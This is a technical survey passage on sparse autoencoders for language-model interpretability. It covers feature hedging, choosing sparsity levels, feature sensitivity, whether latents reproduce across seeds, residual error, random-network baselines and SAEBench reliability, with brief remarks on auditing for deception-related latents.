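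To measure hedging in real SAEs, the researchers added 64 latents to a trained dictionary and continued training. For comparison, they also continued training the original dictionary on the same text. If an old latent had been standing in for a missing feature, its direction should change once that feature had its own latent. For example, after a new latent for style sheets in web pages appeared, the old latent that changed most was for "rel", an HTML attribute mainly used to link to style sheets.

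They tested dictionaries of 128 to 65,536 latents and found hedging in all of them, but much more in the small ones. The trend probably exaggerates the benefit of size, because adding 64 latents changes a dictionary of 128 far more than one of 65,536, where most old latents would have no connection to the new ones. Still, the case of "rel" is hard to explain without hedging.

Absorption gets worse as a dictionary grows and hedging gets worse as it shrinks, so changing the size cannot fix both. Matryoshka SAEs are prone to hedging because their inner dictionaries are very small. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso therefore reduce the weight on the inner dictionaries' errors. Absorption removes some of the "elephant" feature from the animal latent's encoder and hedging adds some, so with the right weights the two effects can cancel out.

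In a toy model with one broad feature and three narrow ones, giving the inner dictionary a quarter of the usual weight produced nearly perfect latents. On Gemma 2 2B, making each inner dictionary's weight about three quarters of the next one's outperformed both ordinary and standard Matryoshka SAEs on several tests. But heavier inner weights did better on a test of removing misleading associations, and the researchers could not explain why. They also show that one set of weights can't always balance every feature. This repair seems to me more like tuning than a solution, because nobody can check that the two errors have cancelled without knowing the language model's true features, and nobody knows those.

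### How many latents should be active?

In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue that L0, the average number of active latents, has a correct value, and that an SAE with too few active latents learns the wrong features. Many papers instead treat L0 as a free choice. They plot reconstruction error against L0 and prefer whichever SAE has the lowest error at a given L0.

In one experiment, researchers generated activations from 50 known features, with an average of 11 present in each activation. They then trained SAEs with an L0 (the average number of active latents) of 5, 11 and 18. At an L0 of 11, the SAE learned every feature exactly. At 18, it learned many features correctly but mixed others together. At 5, every latent was a mixture of features.

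Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared an SAE that had learned mixtures of features with one they built from the true features, allowing each an L0 of 5. The mixed dictionary had a squared error of 2.73 and the true one 4.88, so the correct dictionary would look much worse on the usual plot of reconstruction against sparsity. They also prove that when L0 is too low, small changes to the true dictionary can reduce the error, so training moves away from it even if it starts there. They confirmed this in a test with five features, two of them present on average, where lowering L0 from 2 to 1.8 corrupted a dictionary that had started out correct.

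The sparsity objective distorts features for a reason similar to hedging, but the limit is on the number of active latents rather than the size of the dictionary. Since the SAE can't use a latent for every feature that is present, it adds a little of the missing features to the latents it does use. When two features rarely occur together, it subtracts a little of one from the other's latent. A latent for French poetry might then contain a small negative amount of "Harry Potter", a mixture that probably doesn't correspond to anything the model represents.

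One proposed way to find the correct L0 is to measure how similar the latents' directions are to each other. Latents that mix in the same features point in more similar directions, so the average similarity (ignoring signs) should be lowest near the correct L0, as it was in the toy model. On Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the similarity rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, the value at which the latents were also most useful for detecting labelled concepts. Many open SAEs have an L0 below 100, even for larger models.

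This is good evidence that a very low L0 does harm, but much weaker evidence that 200 is the correct value. On one layer of Gemma, the similarity hardly changed over a wide range of L0, and the researchers recommend the measure mainly for ruling out clearly wrong values. For the first-letter task on the same model, the best latents came from SAEs with an L0 of about 25 to 100, depending on the layer, and the best value also differed between letters. At an L0 of 750, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw signs that some latents were active too often and others not often enough, so there may be no single L0 that suits every latent.

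One response is to let each latent learn its own threshold, as JumpReLU SAEs do. In the toy model, these SAEs stayed near the correct L0 across a wide range of penalties. It also helps to start training with too many active latents and reduce the number later. This recovered the true features in the toy model, while starting with too few permanently damaged the learned features.

A larger study suggests another reason to doubt that sparser SAEs are better. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, measured how much each latent contributed to total activation in hundreds of SAEs. The 10 most frequently active latents supplied 7.8% of the total in the median SAE and over 30% in some. Sparser SAEs generally depended more on a few dominant latents, which were also harder to interpret and more likely to duplicate each other. Most evaluations count every latent equally, so an SAE with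 thousands of clear but minor latents can score well even if its dominant ones are hard to interpret. The link between sparsity and dominant latents is a correlation, and Zhang and Wang leave open whether more sparsity separates features or just concentrates activity in fewer latents.

### Latents that miss similar texts

Automated interpretation usually starts from texts that activate a latent, so it can overlook texts that should have activated it but didn't. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, test for such misses directly. They give a language model 15 passages that activate a latent, ask it to write 10 similar ones, and measure the latent's sensitivity, which is the share of new passages that activate it. The prompt contains no description of the latent, so a low score can't result from a bad label.

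The test was applied to a dictionary of about a million latents for Gemma 2 2B. Of the 1,347 latents with very good interpretability scores, 82 were active on no more than half of the new passages, and 23 on no more than a fifth. If a latent for harmful requests had this problem, an auditor reading its examples would see only harmful requests, even if the latent detected only about a fifth of similar requests.

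Raters who didn't know each passage's source judged 79% of the passages that had failed to activate a latent to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of passages that had activated it. So the new passages were mostly fair tests, although a latent might respond to a detail that people don't notice.

Only about 6% of the well-scored latents failed on half or more of the passages, so these failures aren't a reason to distrust every label. But the test covered only latents that were active fairly often and didn't need much context. This excluded 79% of latents in the million-latent dictionaries, and those could easily fail more often.

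Average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 in dictionaries of about 65,000 latents, and between 0.85 and 0.87 in those with a million. Sensitivity was higher when more latents were active. Absorption would produce both trends, but Tian and colleagues did not test how much of the loss it causes. Sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew in all seven SAE designs they compared, including Matryoshka SAEs. Either the nested dictionaries of Matryoshka SAEs leave some absorption, or large dictionaries also lose sensitivity for other reasons, such as splitting a concept so finely that similar texts activate different latents.

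### What better training can fix

Some of these faults look incidental, since researchers can raise L0, learn a threshold for each latent, and stop choosing SAEs by reconstruction error alone. Hedging is harder to fix because even very large dictionaries seem to miss features, but it results from limited dictionary size and would also affect dictionaries that were not sparse.

The sparsity objective itself causes absorption. In the elephant example, the SAE has enough latents, unlimited data and no reconstruction error, but the wrong code still has a lower loss because it is sparser. A better optimiser would only find that code more reliably. Training transcoders with the same penalty also favours absorption. So even if a model's features are sparse directions, the sparsest dictionary may not match them.

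Changing how the SAE selects latents may not be enough either. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) uses matching pursuit, which repeatedly picks the direction that fits best and subtracts it from the activation. On an elephant, a dictionary entry pointing along (1, 1) would still fit best and reconstruct the whole activation in one step, so a limit on the number of steps could still reward learning it.

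Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption by adding the assumption that general features should be useful without the specific ones. That is plausible for "animal" and "elephant", and the tests on Gemma support it. But if a model stored some narrow concept without its broader category, the same training could impose a hierarchy the model doesn't have. The assumption also does not guarantee that two training runs will learn the same useful latents, as *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out.

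## Whether different dictionaries find the same features

If latents are the real parts of a network, two careful teams should find the same list of them. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) breaks this expectation into three requirements. Canonical units must be unique, so that there is only one correct list, complete, so that the list leaves nothing out, and atomic, so that no unit breaks down into simpler ones.

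Feature splitting already raises doubts about uniqueness. In Bricken and colleagues' example, three latents replaced a single base64 latent, one each for letters, digits and base64 that encodes ordinary text. This fits their conjecture that a small dictionary summarises a longer list of features. Testing the conjecture requires finding out whether the extra latents in a large dictionary are finer versions of those in a small one or something new.

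### Stitching dictionaries together

An SAE reconstructs an activation by summing one contribution from each active latent, so researchers can add a latent from one SAE to another and measure how the error changes. Leask and colleagues call this stitching. Suppose an activation contains a feature at strength 1 and a small SAE reconstructs 0.9 of it. Adding a larger SAE's latent for the same feature, which also contributes 0.9, brings the total to 1.8 and raises the squared error from 0.01 to 0.64. If the small SAE had reconstructed none of the feature, adding the latent would reduce the error from 1 to 0.01.

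Testing every combination would take too long, so the researchers sorted latents by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. For GPT-2 Small, they classed a latent from the larger SAE as novel if its similarity to every latent in the smaller one was below 0.7, and as redundant otherwise. For Gemma 2 2B the best cutoff was 0.4, so the boundary is partly a matter of judgement.

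An SAE with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure", but the closest latents in an SAE half that size had a similarity to it of only about 0.3. The smaller SAE's error was 22% higher on text where the "make sure" latent was active than elsewhere, compared with 13% for the larger SAE. Adding all the larger SAE's novel latents to the smaller one cut its error by almost 10%. The smaller dictionary was therefore incomplete, and the same was true of the smaller dictionary at each step up to 12,288 latents.

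They could also swap groups of redundant latents for their counterparts in the larger SAE, which usually reduced the number of active latents. Some of these swaps don't fit the comparison with maps, because a latent in the larger SAE sometimes resembled several in the smaller one, as if it had merged them the way the "red triangle" latent does. With three colours and three shapes, nine such combined latents would be sparser than six separate ones but would contain no additional information.

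### The parts of "Einstein"

If large dictionaries contain merged latents, it should be possible to split them into their parts. Leask and colleagues tried this with a meta-SAE, an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE instead of on a model's activations. They trained it to rebuild each of the 49,152 directions in a GPT-2 dictionary from about four of 2,304 "meta-latents".

The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The meta-latents for rugby included sports, Ireland and words starting with R, and those for the Android operating system included Californian cities.

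A language model then read descriptions of a latent's parts and tried to pick the latent from five options. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of about the same size, and substituting those latents for the meta-latents made the reconstructions only slightly worse. This supports the idea that large dictionaries partly recombine the contents of small ones.

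The decomposition is weaker evidence that the model doesn't represent "Einstein" as a single unit. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the latents' directions. The model might also have a separate Einstein feature that points partly towards "scientist" because the two are related, in which case the decomposition would show related features rather than parts. The meta-latents also come from the same kind of sparsity objective, so they may not be atomic either.

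### Changing only the random seed

One might expect dictionaries of different sizes to differ. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) kept the size, model, data and data order the same and changed only the random seed, which sets the SAE's initial weights.

The latents in a dictionary have no fixed order, so Paulo and Belrose first had to pair them up across dictionaries. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Matching each latent to its nearest counterpart could have given two latents the same partner. They ran the algorithm once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions, and counted a latent as shared only if both runs gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7.

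Two SAEs with about 131,000 latents each, trained on the same layer of Llama 3 8B from different random seeds, shared only 30% of their latents. For two SAEs with about 33,000 latents each on the much smaller Pythia-160M, the overlap was 42%. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight.

Many of these orphans had good labels. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1, but the latent it was matched with in a second SAE was almost unrelated to it. On average, latents that appeared in more of the dictionaries were easier to interpret, but a clear label did not guarantee that a latent would appear in another dictionary.

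Longer training increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries reduced it. The second result counts against the conjecture that dictionaries approach one ideal list of features as they grow.

The 30% figure doesn't apply to every SAE. Leask and colleagues compared GPT-2 dictionaries of the same size and found close matches for 94% of latents. Their dictionaries were mostly smaller and used ReLU with an L1 penalty, whereas Paulo and Belrose mainly used the top-k rule. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between SAEs trained with an L1 penalty, so the type of SAE probably accounts for some of the difference between the two results.

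### Different axes in the same region

A latent might fail to reappear because it was an accident of training, or because the two dictionaries describe the same part of the activation space along different axes. For example, three latents 120 degrees apart can cover a plane. Three latents in another SAE, rotated 60 degrees from the first set, would cover the plane equally well, but the closest directions in the two sets would have a similarity of only 0.5, so none of the latents would match under the 0.7 rule.

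Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 top-k SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on one layer of GPT-2. For each latent, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. About 52% of latents were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5%.

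The unstable latents mattered much less to the model. Switching off stable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than switching off four times as many unstable ones, even though the larger number more than made up for the unstable latents' lower activity. The unstable latents were also more superficial. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their machine-written descriptions, compared with 11% for stable latents, while "phrase" appeared in only 4%, compared with 32% for stable latents. These results are for average text, so a latent with little effect on average could still be important in a few unusual cases.

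The directions of the unstable latents were concentrated in a smaller region than those of the stable ones, and this region closely matched across seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the pattern in artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty of the features could point in any direction, and SAEs recovered them with nearly every seed. The other 20 lay in one plane. The SAEs found the plane, but a typical latent in it reappeared with only about a quarter of the other seeds.

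This is a good explanation of how dictionaries can differ in their individual latents but share a larger region. It also fits Bhalla and colleagues' argument that two SAEs can divide the same curve at different points. But the shared region in GPT-2 is much larger than a plane, spanning roughly 60% of the layer's dimensions by the researchers' measure, so two SAEs can share it and still give a researcher very different latents to interpret. Gerasimov and colleagues also acknowledge that other mechanisms may cause some of the instability.

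### Making dictionaries agree

In *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (2025), Xiangchen Song, Aashiq Muhamed and colleagues argue, against the pessimistic reading of these results, that researchers can make separate training runs agree and should treat agreement as an essential test of an SAE. If every run gives different latents, other teams can't easily replicate a finding about one latent, and researchers have to relabel the whole dictionary each time they retrain it.

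Their measure uses the same one-to-one pairing but takes the average similarity instead of counting the pairs above a cutoff:

consistency = (1/n) Σ |aᵢ · bᵢ|

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the directions of the i-th matched pair, scaled to length 1, and n is the number of latents. On Pythia-160M, top-k SAEs with 16,384 latents scored about 0.80.

This figure can't be compared directly with the 30% and 42%, because it is an average similarity and they are shares of latents that pass a cutoff. If half the pairs were identical and the other half had a similarity of 0.6, the average would be 0.80, but only half the latents would pass the 0.7 cutoff. The researchers also tried many training settings and reported the most consistent one, so 0.80 is what an SAE can achieve, not what is typical. Agreement was much better for common latents, with an average similarity of 0.96 for the most frequently active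 group and 0.51 for the rarest.

Song and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for optimism. A dictionary meets what they call the spark condition if no activation can be written in two different ways using at most k of its latents. If two dictionaries both meet this condition and both rebuild the data perfectly with k latents, then with enough suitable data they must be identical, apart from the order and scaling of their entries. In a test with 16 artificial features in eight dimensions, top-k SAEs scored 0.97 for similarity to the true features, compared with 0.63 for SAEs with an L1 penalty.

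The theorem doesn't show that a real SAE's dictionary will be unique. Real SAEs don't rebuild activations perfectly, and the number of examples the theorem assumes is k times the square of the number of ways to choose k latents from the dictionary. For 16,384 latents with only two active at once, that is already about 36 quadrillion examples. SAEs may need far fewer in practice, as the toy ones did.

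Findings also conflict on which SAEs are most consistent. Song and colleagues found top-k SAEs more consistent than those with an L1 penalty, partly because their L1 dictionaries contained many latents that were hardly ever active. Gerasimov and colleagues found the reverse. At about the same sparsity, 81% of latents in their L1 SAEs were stable, compared with 52% for top-k, although the L1 SAEs explained less of the variance (83% against 89%).

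Training on more data makes SAEs' features more consistent, up to a point. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, 5 million tokens were enough to come close to the reference on reconstruction, but only 2% of the latents matched by Paulo and Belrose's standard. With 50 million tokens, 29% matched, so reconstruction alone is a poor guide to how much data is needed for features to match. But when Gerasimov and colleagues trained on up to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8% instead of falling to zero.

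Another option is to train several SAEs and keep the features they share. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from many seeds, removed near-duplicates, and built a new dictionary from those most likely to reappear. After brief further training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE. This is a practical fix for anyone who has enough compute for the extra training runs. The conference abstract of *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* recommends stability as a "practical faithfulness filter".

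Such a filter can remove artifacts of a single run, but not errors that recur in every run. In the elephant example, the sparsity objective favours absorption whatever the seed, so two SAEs could agree exactly on a latent for "animals other than elephants". Disagreement between runs doesn't prove that the latents are wrong, either. When Song and colleagues gave SAEs twice as many latents as there were true features, similarity to the true features was 0.95, but similarity between runs was only 0.77, because each run had several good candidates for the same feature.

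### What the dictionaries leave out

Even if every SAE found the same latents, the list might be incomplete. Adding latents reduces the reconstruction error, but Gao and colleagues found that the error levels off above zero as dictionaries grow. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) examines what the error consists of.

"Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders" separates an SAE's error, the difference between the original activation and its reconstruction, into a part that a linear map can predict from the activation and a part that it can't. Suppose an activation is (a, b), and the SAE reconstructs a exactly but has no latent for the second coordinate. The error is then (0, b), which a linear map can calculate from the activation. We would therefore expect directions that the dictionary has not learned yet to produce linear error,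 and a larger dictionary might learn them. If the SAE got b wrong only when a was also present, no linear map could reproduce the error exactly.

Across SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and 9B, the linear map predicted 15% to 72% of the variance in the error. The size of the error was even more predictable, and large and small SAEs mostly did poorly on the same tokens. The error is therefore not just random noise.

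In the middle layers of both models, larger dictionaries had less linear error but about the same nonlinear error, provided the number of active latents stayed about the same. If that trend continues, making dictionaries larger will never remove the nonlinear error. This prediction is an extrapolation to much larger SAEs, and in other layers the nonlinear error shrank somewhat as dictionaries grew.

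Engels and colleagues then trained new SAEs on each part. The SAE for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its latents were slightly harder to interpret. These differences are small, but they suggest that the nonlinear part is something other than ordinary features that SAEs have yet to learn. The nonlinear part also affects the model's predictions, since each part harmed them roughly in proportion to its size.

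A weak encoder doesn't seem to be the main cause. When the researchers kept the same dictionary but chose the active latents with a slower step-by-step search, total unexplained variance fell by 3 to 5%, and the nonlinear part hardly changed.

### Several codes for one activation

The same search also raises an awkward question about which latents are "really" active. A dictionary with more directions than dimensions can offer several equally sparse descriptions of one activation. Take three directions of length 1:

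d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0.6, 0.8), d₃ = (0, 1)

The activation (1.6, 0.8) equals both d₁ + d₂ and 1.6d₁ + 0.8d₃. Both codes use two latents and leave no error. If the labels for d₁, d₂ and d₃ were "Germany", "physicist" and "electricity", the first code would mean "Germany" and "physicist", and the second would mean a stronger "Germany" and "electricity".

An L1 penalty would favor the first code because its values add up to 2 instead of 2.4, while a top-k rule would favor neither. The encoder returns one code, but a different encoder for the same dictionary might return the other. Researchers could add a rule, such as choosing the code with more typical values, but they would need a reason to think the rule picks out what the model represents.

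The spark condition excludes this problem by assumption. The three directions above violate it when two latents can be active at once, and so do any three in a single plane, including the 20 artificial features that Gerasimov and colleagues' SAEs failed to identify. The theorem therefore guarantees a unique dictionary only when small groups of directions are linearly independent. In high-dimensional activations most such groups may well be independent, but the unstable latents suggest that some are not.

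### Can an explanation be useful without being unique?

Leask and colleagues conclude that SAEs can still be useful, and advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and choose the one that suits the task. Paulo and Belrose also conclude that SAEs can be useful. They describe the latents as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activation space, not a universal list of the features the model uses.

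Two dictionaries can divide the same plane into different features and still lead researchers to the same prediction about how removing the whole plane would affect the model. Similarly, two surveyors can use different axes for the same field and agree on where the well is. Researchers can also make discoveries with a dictionary whose features aren't unique, as long as they can confirm what they find in some other way.

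The reply works less well when the claim is about the latents themselves. A researcher might count the latents in an attribution graph to show how complicated a computation is, or say that a model treats two ideas as one because they share a latent. In either case, the researcher needs to know that the result would hold with a new seed and a different dictionary size. Repeating the analysis on a few dictionaries is an obvious precaution, and it takes much less compute than training the language model.

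Claims that something is absent need the most caution. If an auditor finds no latent for deceiving users, a larger dictionary or one trained with a different seed might still contain one. The reconstruction error might also contain relevant information that the dictionary missed.

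## Whether the features belong to the model or to the data

An SAE is trained on activations, which depend on both the model's weights and the input text. Even if every training run produced the same latents, they might therefore reflect patterns in the text more than what the model does with it. In *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?*, Stefan Heimersheim worries that SAEs find the features of the dataset rather than those of the model.

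Suppose developers train a language model on text that excludes Wikipedia, and researchers then train an SAE on the model's activations using text that includes Wikipedia. Heimersheim expects the SAE to learn latents for things like Wikipedia's citation format, because these latents help it compress the activations, even though the model never learned to represent such things. Training both on the same text would not fully solve the problem, since a pattern can be common in that text without the model using it.

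Whether features belong to the model or to the data could matter for safety. An SAE trained on a model's activations while it plays strategy games might learn a latent that seems to detect strategic deception, when the model is using a broader feature for power dynamics. A monitor based on that latent would work in those games but could miss deception elsewhere. Heimersheim is not confident that SAEs have this fault, and wouldn't demand evidence that the features belong to the model from people who treat SAEs only as a useful tool.

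### Giraffes and their attributes

Lucius Bushnaq illustrates the worry with an imaginary model that draws animals on request. The first half of the network converts the request into fifty numbers, each measuring an attribute such as furriness, size or tail length. The second half uses those numbers to draw the animal. Bushnaq expects an SAE trained on the second half to learn latents for "giraffe" and "elephant", and perhaps "fat giraffe" if the dictionary is larger, although that half works only with attributes.

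If the dictionary is large enough, the sparsity penalty favours a single "giraffe" latent over separate latents for a giraffe's attributes, just as it favours "red triangle" over "red" and "triangle". But if someone set the fifty numbers to describe a unicorn, the model would draw one, even if it had never seen a unicorn in training. Someone who had only a list of animal latents would have no reason to expect this.

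One reply is that a language model does a huge number of things, but only a few at any moment. Attributes that are always active when it describes an animal are rare across all its text, so they are still sparse. A dictionary that has to cover thousands of subjects may also have too few latents to represent a thousand animals separately when fifty attributes would do. This is a good reason to expect SAEs to work better on language models than on the drawing model. The argument is weaker for dictionaries with millions of latents, which can represent many more animals individually.

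Bushnaq has also argued that a model could use both animal features and attribute features. Some circuits might look up facts about elephants, while others respond to size in animals, houses and economies. The activation for an elephant would then equal the elephant direction at full strength, and also the sum of its attribute directions at full strength. No dictionary could assign both sets of values, because their sum would be twice the activation. Critics answer that if "elephant" is only a sum of attributes, the model has no separate concept of an elephant. A dictionary of attributes would then be correct, but the sparsity penalty could still favour a dictionary of animals. Bushnaq prefers to decompose the weights and see which directions each circuit reads.

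### SAEs trained on random networks

Researchers can separate the model's contribution from the text's by removing what the model has learned, as Adebayo and colleagues did to test saliency maps. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several randomised versions of each.

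One version was the model before any training. In another, the researchers replaced every weight with random noise that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights in that matrix. A third did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the table that converts each token into its first activation. The last was a control that the researchers expected to fail. It kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared, so two occurrences of the same word had unrelated embeddings.

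They then labelled 100 latents from each SAE and scored the labels by fuzzing. For the largest model, the scores of the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The random models' reconstruction scores were also generally closer to the trained model's than to the control's. Label scores separated trained from random models better when the models were small, which fits with an earlier study in which Bricken and colleagues could tell a trained one-layer model from a random one.

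Many latents from the random models were simple. One was active on "trainers", another on "papers", and a third on the token "lat", which appears in "latimes", "superlatively" and the surname "Dovlatov". Such latents can arise in a random network because each token always starts from the same embedding. A label like "the word 'papers'" is easy to write and predicts well when the latent is active, but it doesn't show what a model has learned.

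To measure this simplicity, Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each latent's activation was spread across different tokens:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token i, among the passages that activate it most. H is 0 if all the activation falls on one token, and ln 8, or about 2.1, if it is spread evenly over eight. In trained models H rose in later layers, as one would expect if later latents were more abstract. In random models H tended to be lower, and the latents did not become more complex with depth.

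A high value of H does not by itself show that a latent depends on what the model has learned, because the control's latents also had high values. They were active on many different tokens, with no pattern that a label could describe. Only the trained models had latents that were active on many different tokens and still matched their labels well. This is the study's best evidence in favour of SAEs, since it shows that some latents do depend on what the model has learned.

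Heap and colleagues offer two explanations for the similar scores. The first is that text is already sparse and a random network preserves this. If an input x is a sum of a few directions, so that x = Dz with most of z equal to zero, multiplying it by any weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed, but the same few entries of z are active, so an SAE could still find them. The second explanation is that random networks make their inputs sparser. When the researchers passed word embeddings or random noise through a random two-layer network, SAEs could describe the outputs more sparsely than the inputs. They don't know which explanation matters more.

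The result may not apply to every kind of data. Heap and colleagues cite a study of chess models in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. They suggest that a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare in the way most words are.

### Planted features

Another way to test SAEs is to create activations from known features and count how many of those features the SAE finds. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and added about 20 of them together to make each activation. They gave every SAE 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, so both settings matched how the activations were made.

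When all the features were equally common, a top-k SAE found 99.9% of them. Three other designs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. BatchTopK, which fixes the average number of active latents across a batch instead of the number for each activation, matched only three of the 3,200 features with a similarity above 0.8.

In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but top-k found 43% of the features, while the other three found only 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. The very low figure therefore doesn't apply to every SAE, but the results show that an SAE can explain most of the variance while missing most of the features.

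The test is harder than real conditions because more features are active relative to the number of dimensions. It has 20 active features in 100 dimensions, or one for every five, whereas the researchers' main SAEs for Gemma 2 2B use one active latent for about every 14. But the planted features occur independently, which makes the test easier because the SAE doesn't have to deal with hierarchies or correlations. Top-k found the equally common features, so an impossible task can't explain why the other designs failed.

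### Dictionaries with random parts

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with SAEs that were partly prevented from learning. In one version, the decoder's directions stayed random while the encoder learned. In another, the encoder's weights stayed random while its thresholds and the decoder learned. A "soft-frozen" version let each decoder direction move but kept its similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or higher.

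They tested these SAEs on reconstruction and three other tasks. The first scored machine-written labels. The second, sparse probing, selected the one or five latents that best detected a concept, such as a profession, and trained a classifier on them. The third was an editing test called RAVEL. After a successful edit, the model might place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language people speak in Paris.

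These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, averaged over three seeds:

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

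Labels scored 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. Even with a random encoder, about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

Korznikov and colleagues overstate their result when they say their baselines "match" trained SAEs. They compare the trained SAE with whichever baseline does best on each test, and no single baseline does well on every test. The random decoder comes close on probing but falls far behind on editing, while the soft-frozen decoder does the reverse. Across several layers and models, trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on variance explained, 21 of 30 on single-latent probing, and 20 of 30 on editing.

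The soft-frozen SAE can also learn much more than its name suggests. A latent with a similarity of 0.8 to its random starting direction r points along 0.8r + 0.6u, where u is a direction at right angles to r. Training can choose u, so the latent can reach a similarity of about 0.6 to almost any feature, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The researchers calculate that there is almost no chance that a given feature has a similarity of 0.8 or more to any random starting direction, but a latent can be useful without matching a feature that closely. When the minimum similarity to the starting direction was raised to 0.95, variance explained fell to 0.69, while single-latent probing still scored 0.64 and editing 0.68.

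The small gaps are still a problem for treating these scores as proof of real features. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of latents, some will match any given concept by chance. A high probing score could therefore reflect the size of the dictionary as much as the quality of its latents.

The editing results are hard to interpret because an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. The score averages how often an edit changes the intended fact and how well it leaves other facts alone, so such an edit would get 0 on the first part and close to 1 on the second. On a later layer of Gemma and on Llama 3 8B, fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53. One SAE with a random decoder explained none of the variance in Llama's activations and still scored 0.49. At those layers the test can hardly distinguish a good dictionary from a useless one, so only the result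 from Gemma's middle layer is very informative.

### How reliable are the benchmarks?

The probing and editing tests come from SAEBench, the standard suite for comparing SAEs. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) checked six of SAEBench's measures and concluded that researchers should stop using two.

Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) starts with a probe trained on biased examples, such as a set in which all the doctors are men, and measures how much of the bias disappears when researchers remove the latents most associated with gender. In Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP), researchers remove the latents that matter most to a probe for one class, such as a profession, and check whether probes for other classes still work.

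Chanin tracked SAEs through training and found that both scores fell when the test removed 500 latents, as if training made the SAEs worse. SCR fell for two of four SAEs even at its usual setting of 10 latents.

Chanin tested which measures track real quality using SynthSAEBench-16k, a set of artificial activations built from 16,384 known features. About two thirds of the features form 128 trees, in which a narrow feature can occur only when its broader parent does, and features with the same parent never occur together. The rest belong to no tree. Some features are much more common than others. Chanin trained 35 SAEs of five designs on these activations, each with 4,096 latents, and measured how closely their directions matched the true ones. He also built a perfect dictionary from the 4,096 most common features.

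The perfect dictionary scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. With 500 latents removed, SCR's correlation with true quality was −0.64, so better SAEs tended to get worse scores. At its usual setting, TPP had almost no correlation with true quality (−0.03).

Sparse probing did much better. Its correlation with true quality reached 0.82 for concepts that combined features inside and outside the SAE's range. But when probes used 16 latents to detect single features, they scored above 0.99 for nearly every SAE, even though the SAEs' average similarity to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The test is therefore useful for identifying poor SAEs but less useful for ranking good ones. The most reliable version uses 113 datasets instead of five.

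Chanin estimates that when researchers run the five-dataset test once on each SAE, a difference below about 0.035 with one latent could be noise. The trained SAE's lead over the random decoder was 0.03, which is below that threshold. With five latents, the lead was 0.05, above the threshold of about 0.012. The estimate leaves out variation between training runs, but the five-latent result is still better evidence than the one-latent result that training the decoder helped.

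Korznikov and colleagues also tried SynthSAEBench, where their three weaker designs had average similarities of 0.31 to 0.50. Chanin's SAEs did better with the benchmark's recommended settings. The two studies measured similarity somewhat differently, but the contrast suggests that poor training explains part of the failure to find planted features.

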